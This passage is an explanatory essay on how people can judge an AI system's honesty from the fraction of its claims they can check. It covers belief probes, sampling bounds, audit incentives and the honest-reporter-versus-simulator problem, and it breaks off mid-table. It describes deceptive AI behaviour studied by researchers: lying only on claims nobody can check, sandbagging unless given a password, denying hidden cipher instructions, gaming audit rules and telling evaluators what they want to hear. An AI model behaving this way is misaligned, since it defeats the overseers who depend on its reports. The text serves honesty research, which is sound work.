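# Verifying the honesty of AI systems by checking some of their claims

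## What does it mean to check an AI system's honesty when most of its claims cannot be checked?

An AI system is honest when it says what it believes to be true. People who rely on such a system want to verify its honesty, but they can check only some of its claims. So they check what they can, then decide how much the result should raise or lower their trust in the other claims. Most research on that decision concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.

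Suppose a battery manufacturer asks an AI research assistant whether to switch to a new electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside a cell. The assistant reads the literature, runs simulations and delivers a report of 200 claims. The manufacturer's engineers can check 40 of them, for example by opening a cited paper or redoing a calculation. They cannot check the other 160, which include most of the claims that matter to the decision, such as how the electrolyte will behave after ten years and whether the assistant ran the simulations the way it describes. If the engineers check all 40 and find no mistakes, what they learn about the other 160 depends first on which property of the 40 they were checking.

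### Honesty and truthfulness

Truthfulness is saying what is in fact true. Honesty is saying what one believes to be true, whether or not it is. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give both a mathematical form. A question asks for the value of some quantity Y. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if no other answer seems more probable to the system, given the information it has:

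$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid \text{information}) \;\ge\; \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{information}) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}$$

The subscript A marks these as probabilities in the system's own picture of the world, which may be wrong. An honest answer can therefore be a weak guess. If the assistant puts 40% on one supplier being the cheapest, 35% on a second and 25% on a third, then naming the first is honest, even though that answer is more likely wrong than right. Any system can meet this standard, however little it knows, while truthfulness may be too much to ask of a system with gaps in its knowledge. (Friedl and colleagues also prove that the two coincide for a system that is capable and well informed enough.)

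Honesty and truthfulness can combine in four ways:

| What the assistant writes | What it believes | What is the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2019 trial used 48 cells." | 48 cells | 48 cells | Honest and truthful |
| "The supplier's plant is in Poland." | It is in Poland | It moved to Hungary last month | Honest but false |
| "No cell caught fire in the trial." | Two caught fire | Two caught fire | Dishonest and false |
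| "The electrolyte is not toxic." | It is toxic (the assistant misread a safety table) | It is not toxic | Dishonest but true |

The claim about the plant is false but not a lie, because the assistant passed on the best information it had. A case like the toxicity claim requires only a mistaken belief and some pressure to hide it, for instance because training has rewarded good news. If a model is mistaken about the answer to a yes-or-no question and lies about it, the answer it gives is always true.

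An ordinary fact-check compares an AI system's statement with the fact, but not with what the system believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that AI developers often present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, so that a model seems more honest because it knows more. The 40 correct claims in the engineers' check show that the assistant was truthful on those claims, but they are evidence of honesty only to the extent that it knew the right answers and could have said something else. An error would be just as ambiguous, since it could be a lie or a mistake.

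Researchers disagree about whether lying also requires an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues include this intention in their definition, though they build it into their scenarios and do not test for it separately. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, leave it out. If a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and the model offers "Toronto", they count that as a lie, although nobody is deceived. They use this wider sense because it covers exactly the false statements that someone could in principle catch using only what the model knows, which may be the only evidence available for claims beyond human knowledge. The wider sense also fits the definition of honesty above.

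Neither version covers omissions. The assistant could write 200 honest claims but leave out the one fact that would have changed the decision, and checking each claim would not reveal that.

### When a language model believes something

Comparing a language model's statements with its beliefs assumes that it has beliefs, which some researchers doubt. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pre-training), then train it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings to change how it behaves (fine-tuning). Sceptics argue that a system whose basic operation is predicting text doesn't know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains.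 A model might likewise keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text.

They leave open whether any model does so, and the usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't carry over well to models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but there is no obvious way to pay a model and no reason to think it would care. But researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They can then train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether the sentence the model is reading is true.

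Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for concluding that a probe has found something like a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy, which requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on settled facts that the model ought to know. Accuracy on such facts is not enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that other researchers had trained, which scored above 80% on common facts, and found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had not been tracking truth. The second condition, coherence, therefore requires the readings to agree across rephrasings and respect logic. The third, uniformity, requires the same internal code to work for cities, numbers and any other subject. The evidence they cite on this is mildly discouraging,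 since the code seems to differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities.

Their last condition is that the model has to rely on the representation when it generates text. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. If they push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the representation was probably functioning as a belief.

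In most experiments on honesty, researchers settle for a behavioural definition. Ren and colleagues count a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if the model is under no pressure to lie and the answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also direct a traveller to Paris if they ask how to get to the French capital.

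### Comparing answers under pressure with neutral answers

The usual test follows from that definition. Ren and colleagues first give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, such as a job whose holder would prefer a false answer. In separate conversations, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. A second language model reduces each reply to a definite answer, and a program compares the answers. If the neutral replies disagree, the model counts as having no belief about the fact, and therefore as not lying. Evasive replies don't count as lies either.

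In some of their experiments, Wang and colleagues define honesty with explicit thresholds. They sample 20 answers to each neutral question and keep only the questions that the original model gets right at least 75% of the time. They call a model honest on a question if its accuracy under pressure stays within 20 percentage points of that neutral score.

The version that Ren and colleagues use compares the model with itself, so it needs no answer key to judge honesty, and in principle the engineers could run it on all 200 claims. Some independent evidence also supports its results. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its replies matched the test's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

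This test assumes that the model's neutral answer shows what it believed under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a case where that assumption may fail in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was another model, Qwen. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which contradicts what it says in a neutral setting, so the test would record a lie. But the researchers found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this claim, which wasn't the case when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They interpret this to mean that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

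Role-play causes a related problem. One scenario in Ren and colleagues' benchmark is about a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini responded with a scene that described the agent's posture and pulse. An actor who says false lines on stage isn't lying to anyone, and it's unclear whether Gemini was lying either.

The difficulty grows when researchers fine-tune a model to say false things, which is how they produce many of their test cases. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green might still believe that it is blue, might come to believe that it is green, or might learn the response as a reflex with no belief behind it. The model would be lying only in the first case. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with a model that they trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained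 a password. As one check, they had the model continue the conversation in the user's voice to see whether the simulated user would object to the answer. The model reported an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, which suggests that it knew they were wrong, but it also reported one after 40% of the correct solutions.

The most serious case for uncheckable claims is probably a model that keeps up a lie in every setting where anyone thinks to ask. Its neutral answer is then false as well, so the comparison cannot reveal the lie. Cooney and colleagues describe a circular problem. Proving that a model secretly believes something already means detecting a lie, so researchers can build confirmed examples only of lies that are somehow detectable. Their approach is to look for the belief's effect on another task. They trained models to believe that the user is a woman (or, in other versions, a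 man) and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then gave the models unfamiliar tasks where gender matters but is not the subject, such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The newer of their two base models acted on the trained belief in 78% of such cases and the older one in 60%. This again tests the condition of use, through behaviour, and gives better evidence of belief than a direct answer. But it works only if the belief affects some task that people can check.

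### Why people cannot check some claims

A claim is checkable if the people relying on it can establish, with the resources they have, whether it is true or whether the model was honest in making it. So the figure of 40 is specific to these engineers and their budget. They can't check the other 160 claims for several reasons, and a bigger budget or a longer wait would make only some of those claims checkable.

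| Why the engineers cannot check it | Example from the report | Would money or time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard for people | "This 300-page derivation of the reaction rate has no gap." | Perhaps, with better experts or tools |
| Too costly | "None of the 9,000 patents in this field covers the process." | Yes, money |
| About the future | "The electrolyte's price will halve within five years." | Yes, time |
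| About facts only the model has seen | "The third simulation run crashed, and I repeated it." | Only if someone kept a record |
| About the model's own internals | "The client's preference did not affect my recommendation." | Perhaps, with better research tools |
| No agreed answer | "The fire risk is ethically acceptable." | No, as far as truth goes |

Claims about the future become checkable with time, but often too late to be useful. The manufacturer, for example, has to choose an electrolyte now. Claims that are too hard to check can remain so even when people have all the relevant data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone whose laser scanner sends the same stream of points to its computer and to a human operator. The computer can infer the shapes of nearby objects from those points, but the human can't read them. Tools sometimes make such claims checkable. Astronomers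 inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but could not observe it as a planet until Johann Galle turned a telescope on it in 1846.

When only the model has seen the relevant facts, the obstacle to checking its claims is usually a missing record, and spending money later may not recover it. Wang and colleagues built an artificial case by fine-tuning a model to obey extra instructions written in a cipher and to deny knowing of any. An overseer who cannot read the cipher cannot tell that the denial is false, although the model's obedience shows that it understands the instructions.

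Claims about a model's own internals raise a further doubt, because the model itself may not know the answer. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest. The assistant might sincerely but wrongly write that the client's preference played no part.

When a question has no agreed answer, we can check only whether an AI system is honest about it, not whether its answer is true. Herrmann and Levinstein mention free will and the soundness of Keynesian economics as subjects that can't go into a test of accuracy, since nobody can supply the answer key. A model can still be dishonest about such questions, for example by telling one client that a risk is acceptable and another that it isn't while its own view stays the same.

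### Checks that train and checks that measure

The engineers can use the 40 checkable claims in two ways. They can pass the results to the assistant's developer, who fine-tunes the model to give more answers like the good ones and fewer like the bad, or they can leave the model unchanged and use the results to estimate how honest it is. A claim used for training is a poor measure of honesty afterwards, because the model may have learned that particular answer, or that type of answer, without becoming more honest in general. If the developer trains on all 40, the engineers need fresh claims to find out whether the training worked.

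As Friedl and colleagues stress, the feedback a developer gives in training cannot depend on facts the developer cannot observe, so nobody can reward an answer on the 160 for being right. Wang and colleagues imitate this situation in their experiments by using labelled examples from unrelated subjects but no labels from the settings in which they will test the model, even though they could easily produce such labels. Any improvement in the test settings then has to come from honesty carrying over from the unrelated subjects.

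Besides counting errors, the engineers could test a lie detector, meaning any method that flags statements a model makes while believing them false. Researchers commonly score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If 4 of the 40 claims were lies and 36 were honest, there would be 144 pairs of a lie and an honest claim, and an AUROC of 0.75 would mean that the detector gave the lie the higher score in 108 of them. To calculate AUROC, the engineers need to know which claims were lies, and that depends on what the assistant believed as well as what was true. They might be able to determine this for the 40 claims, but they have no such labels for the 160.

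## How much can a random sample of checked claims show?

A check tells people most about the rest of a report when any claim in it could have been checked. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers can afford to check any 40 of the 200 claims. After the assistant delivers its report, they pick 40 at random, so each claim has a one-in-five chance of being checked. Suppose also, for now, that a check always reveals whether a claim was a lie, and that all 40 claims pass.

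### Drawing from the whole report

If the report contains 10 lies, a clean sample means that all 10 ended up among the 160 unchecked claims. Imagine placing the lies one at a time. The first escapes with probability 160/200. That leaves 159 unchecked places out of 199, so the next escapes with probability 159/199, and so on down to the tenth:

$$\frac{160}{200}\times\frac{159}{199}\times\cdots\times\frac{151}{191}\approx 0.10$$

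A report with 10 lies would therefore pass about one time in ten. A report with 20 lies would pass less than 1% of the time, but one with a single lie would pass 80% of the time. If the engineers initially thought it equally likely that the assistant had told no lies or exactly 10, finding no lies in the sample should raise their confidence that it told none from 50% to about 91%.

In practice they don't start with two neat possibilities, so they may prefer an upper limit on the rate of lies. Call that rate *q*, and treat the report as so long that one draw hardly affects the next. Each check then passes with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* checks all pass with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *q* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

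$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *q* is close to −*q* when *q* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

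| Checks, all passed | Upper limit on the rate of lies | Shortcut 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% |

Since the sample of 40 is a large part of the report's 200 claims, an exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit of 12 lies, or 6%. Imperfect checks raise the limit. If the engineers recognise only 80% of the lies they examine, the 7.2% in the table becomes 9%.

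A 95% limit of 7.2% means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean sample of 40 would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 7.2%, because that probability also depends on what the engineers believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when they feed into later decisions. For example, a manufacturer that treated 7.2% as its estimate would plan for 14 lies in a report that may well contain none.

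A low rate of exceptions is also little comfort when a single exception can cause harm. The assistant's claim that none of 9,000 patents covers the process is false if even one does. If only one does, a lawyer who read 60 of the patents at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding it.

### When the 40 are the only checkable claims

Now change one thing. The engineers check 40 claims and all 40 pass, as before, but these are the only claims they are able to check. Write *r* for the rate of lies among the other 160. The share of lies in the whole report is then

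$$0.2\times 0 + 0.8\times r$$

Without a further assumption, the 40 results contain no information about *r*. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the share of lies in the report could be anything from 0% to 80%. If the assistant put 10 lies among the other 160 claims, the engineers would miss them every time, however carefully they worked. If they began undecided between no lies and 10 lies among those 160, they should still be undecided afterwards, because either report would be certain to pass.

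The economist Charles Manski proposed this kind of analysis for missing data in 1989. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, the width of the range equals the share of cases that nobody observed, here 160 out of 200. More checkable claims would narrow the range only slowly. With 60 checkable claims, all matching the assistant's beliefs, it would still run from 0% to 70%.

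Statisticians have long found such ranges frustrating. William Cochran tried them in 1953 for surveys with missing answers and gave them up because the results were so often too conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). But a range of 0% to 80% shows the engineers how much of any narrower answer comes from an assumption and how much from their checks. If they assume that the unchecked claims resemble the checked ones, they get a single number, 0%. If they make a weaker assumption, for example that the assistant lies at most ten percentage points more often where they can't check, they get a range of 0% to 8%. They would have to get the ten-point limit from somewhere other than the 40 checks.

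### Reweighting the checked claims

The engineers might object that they do know something about the 160 unchecked claims. They can read these claims, sort them by subject and compare them with the 40 that were checked. If one subject is rare among the checked claims but common among the rest, they can give the results for that subject more weight.

Statisticians call this importance weighting. It rests on an assumption known as covariate shift, under which the mix of cases differs between two groups but the chance of a given outcome for each kind of case does not. Here that means the assistant lies about calculations equally often whether or not anyone can check them. The weight for a claim of kind *x* is the share of that kind among the unchecked claims divided by its share among the checked ones:

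$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{unchecked}}(x)}{p_{\text{checked}}(x)}$$

Suppose that the engineers had found 4 lies among their 40 claims, distributed like this:

| Kind of claim | Among the 40 checked | Lies found | Among the other 160 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About published papers | 30 (75%) | 1 | 40 (25%) | 1/3 |
| About calculations | 10 (25%) | 3 | 120 (75%) | 3 |

The plain rate is 4 in 40, or 10%. The weighted rate is (1 × 1/3 + 3 × 3)/40, or about 23%. It is higher because the assistant lied mostly about calculations, and most of the unchecked claims are calculations.

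That estimate depends heavily on ten checks. One fewer lie among the calculations would have lowered it by 7.5 points. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a common compromise: raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 leaves the results uncorrected, and a power of 1 corrects them fully. With a power of one half, and weights rescaled to average 1, the estimate in the example is about 17%. This makes the estimate steadier but leaves in some of the bias.

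If all 40 claims pass, the weighted lie rate is zero whatever the weights, but this doesn't confirm that the unchecked claims are fine, because reweighting increases the uncertainty. Ten clean checks on calculations, taken alone, are compatible with a lie rate of up to 26% on calculations, which make up three quarters of what the engineers couldn't check.

The more serious problem arises when some kinds of claim are never checked. *Stratified Learning* (2021) formally requires the checked group to include every kind of case that occurs in the target group. It describes the weights as inverse selection probabilities, so a claim with a one-in-five chance of being checked stands in for five claims like it, and one with a one-in-fifty chance stands in for fifty. The weight for a claim with no chance of being checked has a zero in its denominator. The engineers may therefore check some kinds of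 claim more often than others and correct for it afterwards, as long as every kind has some chance of being checked. If they never check claims about the electrolyte's behaviour after ten years, they have no result to weight.

The engineers can formally avoid this problem by sorting claims into broader categories. If "claims about the electrolyte" is a single category, it includes some checkable claims about today's electrolyte, so every weight is finite. But the covariate-shift assumption then has to hold between claims about today and claims about ten years from now, and between checkable and uncheckable claims. An assistant that lies only where nobody can check would break that assumption within any such category the engineers might choose. Sorting claims by whether the engineers can check them would capture this behaviour, but then the checkable and uncheckable claims would, by definition,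 share no category.

### How the chance of a check changes the incentive to lie

The discussion so far has assumed that the lies stay the same however engineers look for them, but an assistant might adjust to the checks. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI systems the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment.

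Let a lie bring the assistant a gain *g* if nobody checks it and a loss *L* if somebody does, and let an honest claim bring nothing either way. If the probability of a check is *p*, the lie is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. This is negative, and lying does not pay, when

$$p > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

Suppose a lie gains the assistant 1 if it goes undetected and loses it 5 if it is caught. The checks then deter lying when the chance of detection is above 1/6, or about 16.7%. If the engineers pick 40 of the 200 claims at random, *p* is 20%, and the average value of a lie is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. This deters the assistant from lying on any of the 200 claims, including the 160 they don't check. But the margin is thin. If the engineers recognise only 80% of the lies they examine, the overall chance of detection falls to 16% and the average value of a lie rises to +0.04. The threshold also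 rises with the gain, so if one particular lie would gain the assistant 1,000, a loss of 5 deters it only when the chance of detection exceeds 99.5%.

At *p* = 0 the formula reduces to *g*. The loss has dropped out, so a penalty of a million deters no better than a penalty of 5. This is the assistant's position on every claim that it knows the engineers cannot check. The engineers do the same amount of work in both cases, since 40 checks on 200 claims is an average of 20%. But a lottery puts every claim at 20%, whereas a fixed set of checkable claims puts 40 of them at 100% and the other 160 at 0%. A calculating liar would then be honest about the 40 and lie about the rest, and its record would look exactly like an honest assistant's. The probability that counts is the one the assistant itself would assign, so a model that recognises a check could undo the lottery as well. (*Imperfect Recall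 and AI delegation* examines the reverse case, in which an AI system's uncertainty about whether a task is a test helps to keep it in line.)

Raising the penalty has a less obvious drawback when the auditor also responds to incentives, because the auditor then checks less often. In the model used by Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor gains by catching bad answers but loses something with each audit. If a heavy penalty makes bad answers rare, most audits catch nothing, so the auditor does fewer of them. At equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy, a heavier penalty lowers the rate of audits and doesn't change the share of good answers. The engineers can avoid this by committing to 40 checks before they see how the first few turn out.

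How they choose the 40 also matters. If they check the claims the assistant marks as important, the assistant could avoid checks by marking claims as unimportant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this rule in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, then tested some of those reports by replacing one part and seeing whether the answer changed. Each test used only three replacements, so an accurate report could still lose points by chance. If a model is more likely to be tested on the parts it reports as more influential, it can avoid those losses by reporting no influence. In a simulation, an agent that maximised its score reported the influence of only 63% of the parts accurately and set the rest to zero. It reported every part accurately when the choice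 of tests did not depend on its reports, and about 98% of them accurately when just 10% of the tests were chosen that way.

### What the calculation assumes about motives

All of this assumes that the assistant gains from lying and loses from being caught. An honest assistant would need no deterrent, and it's unclear what a fine would mean to a chatbot that has finished its training. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in a weaker sense. A model has an incentive to do something if its training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model ever reasons about rewards. Under this definition, *p* is the share of answers that the developer checks during training, and *L* is how strongly a failed check pushes the model away from what it did. A lie caught after training carries no penalty unless someone retrains the model.

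Current models seem to respond to these incentives mainly when they are stated explicitly. Zhang and colleagues asked five commercial models to choose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always hid influences under the rule that penalised reporting them and told the truth under the other rule. When they saw only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. So a clean record from a current model is probably weak evidence that the threat of checks produced it.

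Training can produce the effect without any such reasoning, but not quite as Becker's model predicts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The scores came from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers are better. The researchers audited a random share of the scores, replacing each with one from stronger reward models and adding a penalty if the original had been much too generous. They varied the chance of an audit and adjusted the penalty to keep the product of the two constant, which in Becker's model should deter equally well.

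One experiment suggests that developers can't make up for rare checks simply by increasing the penalty. After training with a 2% chance of an audit and a large penalty, judge models preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 67.2% of the time, hardly more than the 66.6% after training without audits. With a 20% chance and a penalty one tenth the size, the figure was 71.4%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to noise, since a few very large penalties can dominate a training step. The models were small, with one to two billion parameters, and the judges rated general quality, so this is only indirect evidence about lying.

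In the same experiments, some models were trained without any check on facts, using two reward models that could not distinguish true answers from false ones. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained on its scores invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and models trained on its scores mostly told users how to look things up, inventing facts in only 17% and 30% of cases. Leaving claims unchecked therefore doesn't always lead to more false ones, because what the models learned to do in place of telling the truth depended on what else earned a high score.

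The developer therefore partly controls the gain *g*. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a scheme for students who grade each other's essays. With some probability a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the student's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise the student receives a fixed reward. An unchecked false grade then earns nothing extra, so the expected reward for agreeing with the teaching assistant only has to outweigh the effort of reading the essay properly. This can make honest grading a student's best choice whatever the other students do. Rewarding students for agreeing with each other doesn't guarantee this, since they could all base their grades on something easy to see, such as the number of grammatical errors. A developer could similarly give a fixed score to every claim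 it cannot check. This would stop rewarding persuasive falsehoods on those claims, but it wouldn't reward honesty on them either.

### Checks that come later

Given more time or money, the manufacturer could check some of the 160 claims, such as the price forecast and the claim about patents. If it checks 60 of them and they all pass, the worst-case range for the whole report shrinks from 0%–80% to 0%–50%.

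It needn't check them all to affect the incentives. If it commits today to drawing 12 of the 60 by lot in five years' time, each has a 20% chance of a check, the same as in the original lottery. Repeated draws raise the chance further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for an auditor who inspects *m* of *n* items in each round and notices a fault in an inspected item with probability *d*. Over *c* rounds, the chance of catching a given fault is

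$$1-\left(1-\frac{dm}{n}\right)^c$$

If the engineers drew 40 of 200 claims every year and recognised 80% of the lies they examined, they would catch a given lie with probability 16% in one year and 41% over three. The three-year figure assumes that they have an independent 80% chance of recognising the lie each time they examine it, which is too optimistic if they lack the expertise to recognise it at all. If a claim can never be drawn, the probability of catching a lie in it stays at zero however many years they continue.

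Delay also weakens the deterrent because the developer may have retired the assistant by the time the electrolyte's price is known. The developer could still use the result to train a successor, but its engineers would have learned only about the retired assistant's honesty.

Checking a single forecast later also provides little evidence about honesty, since even well-founded forecasts made with 70% confidence will fail about three times in ten. The engineers would need many forecasts, with their stated probabilities, before a pattern of failures meant much, and even then the assistant might have been sincerely overconfident.

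Delayed checks are probably most useful for claims about the assistant's own work. Computer logs can show whether the third simulation run crashed, for example, and storing logs takes far less work than reading them. If the engineers keep all the logs and later read a random selection, every claim that the logs cover has some chance, when the assistant makes it, of being checked later.

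## Why does a perfect record on checked claims not settle the rest?

Suppose the developer trains the assistant on the 40 claims that the engineers could check, and the new version then passes every further check they can think of. At least two different models would produce that record: an honest reporter, which answers every question with its own best guess, and an evaluator simulator, which answers with whatever its evaluator would judge correct. Their answers match as long as the engineers judge correctly and the honest reporter's best guesses are right, so no number of passed checks will distinguish them. Their answers differ where the engineers would judge wrongly, which is mostly among the claims that the engineers can't check.

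Unlike the calculating liar that random checks can deter, the simulator needs no motive to lie, because it answers every question by the same rule, whether or not anyone is checking. Checking randomly chosen claims exposes it only if the check establishes the truth. If the check is just an engineer's opinion after reading a hard derivation, the simulator passes even when the engineer is wrong.

### A vault with two possible reporters

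*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's locks, sensors and motors. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera recording and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a reassuring video may come from a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training such a system to report what it knows when people ask.

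The obvious method is to attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers train it on simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

Christiano and colleagues show how this could fail by imagining that the predictor and the human each use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor's network might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's network has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The honest reporter locates the diamond in the predictor's network and translates its position into the human's terms. The simulator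 uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude. In the simple cases, both give the same answers. After a theft that nobody could detect on video, the honest reporter says the diamond is gone, while the simulator says it is safe.

Improving the training data makes more claims checkable but leaves the same problem with the rest. A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool a second person, and then supply the true answers. Training on those answers would penalise a reporter that copies the second person's mistakes, but not one that works out everything a person could work out with enough thought. AI assistants could teach people more, but training might then produce a reporter that simulates the better-informed people. The problem would end if people could learn everything the predictor knows, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that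 this could take far more computation than training the predictor did.

Christiano describes a wider class of failure in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A model follows what he calls the instrumental policy if it answers well only because good answers earn a good training score. When people do the scoring, this means telling them what they want to hear. Suppose an AI system infers from a month of talks between executives that a merger is likely, and buys shares for that reason. Its owner would want to know about the merger and the talks, but a system with the instrumental policy would mention them only if that explanation scored best. Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because a model could learn to give whatever answers score well under the new rule.

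### From the story to theorems

Friedl and colleagues state this argument mathematically. They draw a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the facts, the AI system's answer and its reward, and arrows showing what influences what. A variable is observable for the system if an arrow runs directly from it to the system's answer, and latent otherwise. The same distinction applies to the developers. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers see the same reports. Nobody measured sunshine, so it is latent for both, although the system may be able to infer it. The diagram therefore has no arrow directly from sunshine to the reward.

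The theorems concern "robustly capable" systems, which earn the highest possible expected reward however circumstances change. If a robustly capable system is rewarded for reporting the actual wind speed and learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it will stop repeating the zero and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which a system's honest answers are exactly the true ones. The system must be in a position to guess correctly, meaning that whatever it observes, one answer is the most probable and that answer is almost always true. It must also be capable enough. The proof uses a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that in almost all suitable environments, a system's picture of the world approaches the truth as the system approaches robust capability. If the evidence settles the question, the true picture gives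 the right answer a probability of 1. The system's best guess is right once the probability it gives that answer exceeds one half.

A football referee can fail either condition. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time. He is honest when he passes on their mistakes, but his information doesn't establish whether a player was offside. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, so he misuses the information he has. Friedl and colleagues prove that the condition on information holds only where the observations determine the answer with certainty, so most of the assistant's forecasts about the electrolyte would fail it.

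Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even in a system that often can't know the truth, because the system gets the most answers right by giving its best guess. This requires an evaluator who can recognise true answers. The other two theorems cover evaluators who can't always do that.

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the engineers trust anything from a famous laboratory. The assistant can tell that one of the laboratory's calculations is 90% likely to be wrong and that the engineers are 95% likely to accept it. Calling the calculation correct then earns the reward 95% of the time, compared with 5% for calling it wrong. Every robustly capable system will call it correct, which is dishonest.

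Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineers misjudge 5% of calculations at random, they will call a calculation that is 90% likely to be wrong "wrong" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the AI still does better by being honest.

A perfect record can be evidence against honesty if the engineers checking the claims make predictable mistakes. Suppose they have a 5% chance of misjudging each claim, independently of the others, and a simulator can predict their mistakes. An honest assistant that always knew the truth would disagree with the engineers whenever they were wrong, so it would pass all 40 checks with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A perfect simulator would pass every time. If the engineers initially thought the two equally likely, a perfect record should lower their confidence that the assistant is honest from 50% to about 11%.

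Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator judges every training answer correctly but would make mistakes elsewhere. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable system over another, it may still produce the simulator. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator. The same answers score best under both goals in training, but on at least one question outside training, the best answer under one goal is a bad answer under the other.

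Their own example is a system that labels computer code as correct or incorrect, with a human engineer supplying the training labels. With some invented snippets, and an honest reporter that knows the truth about each, it works out like this:

| Snippet | Used in training? | In fact | Engineer's label | Honest reporter | Evaluator simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
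| Sorts a list but drops the last item | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Counts the words in a file | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Charges every customer twice | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
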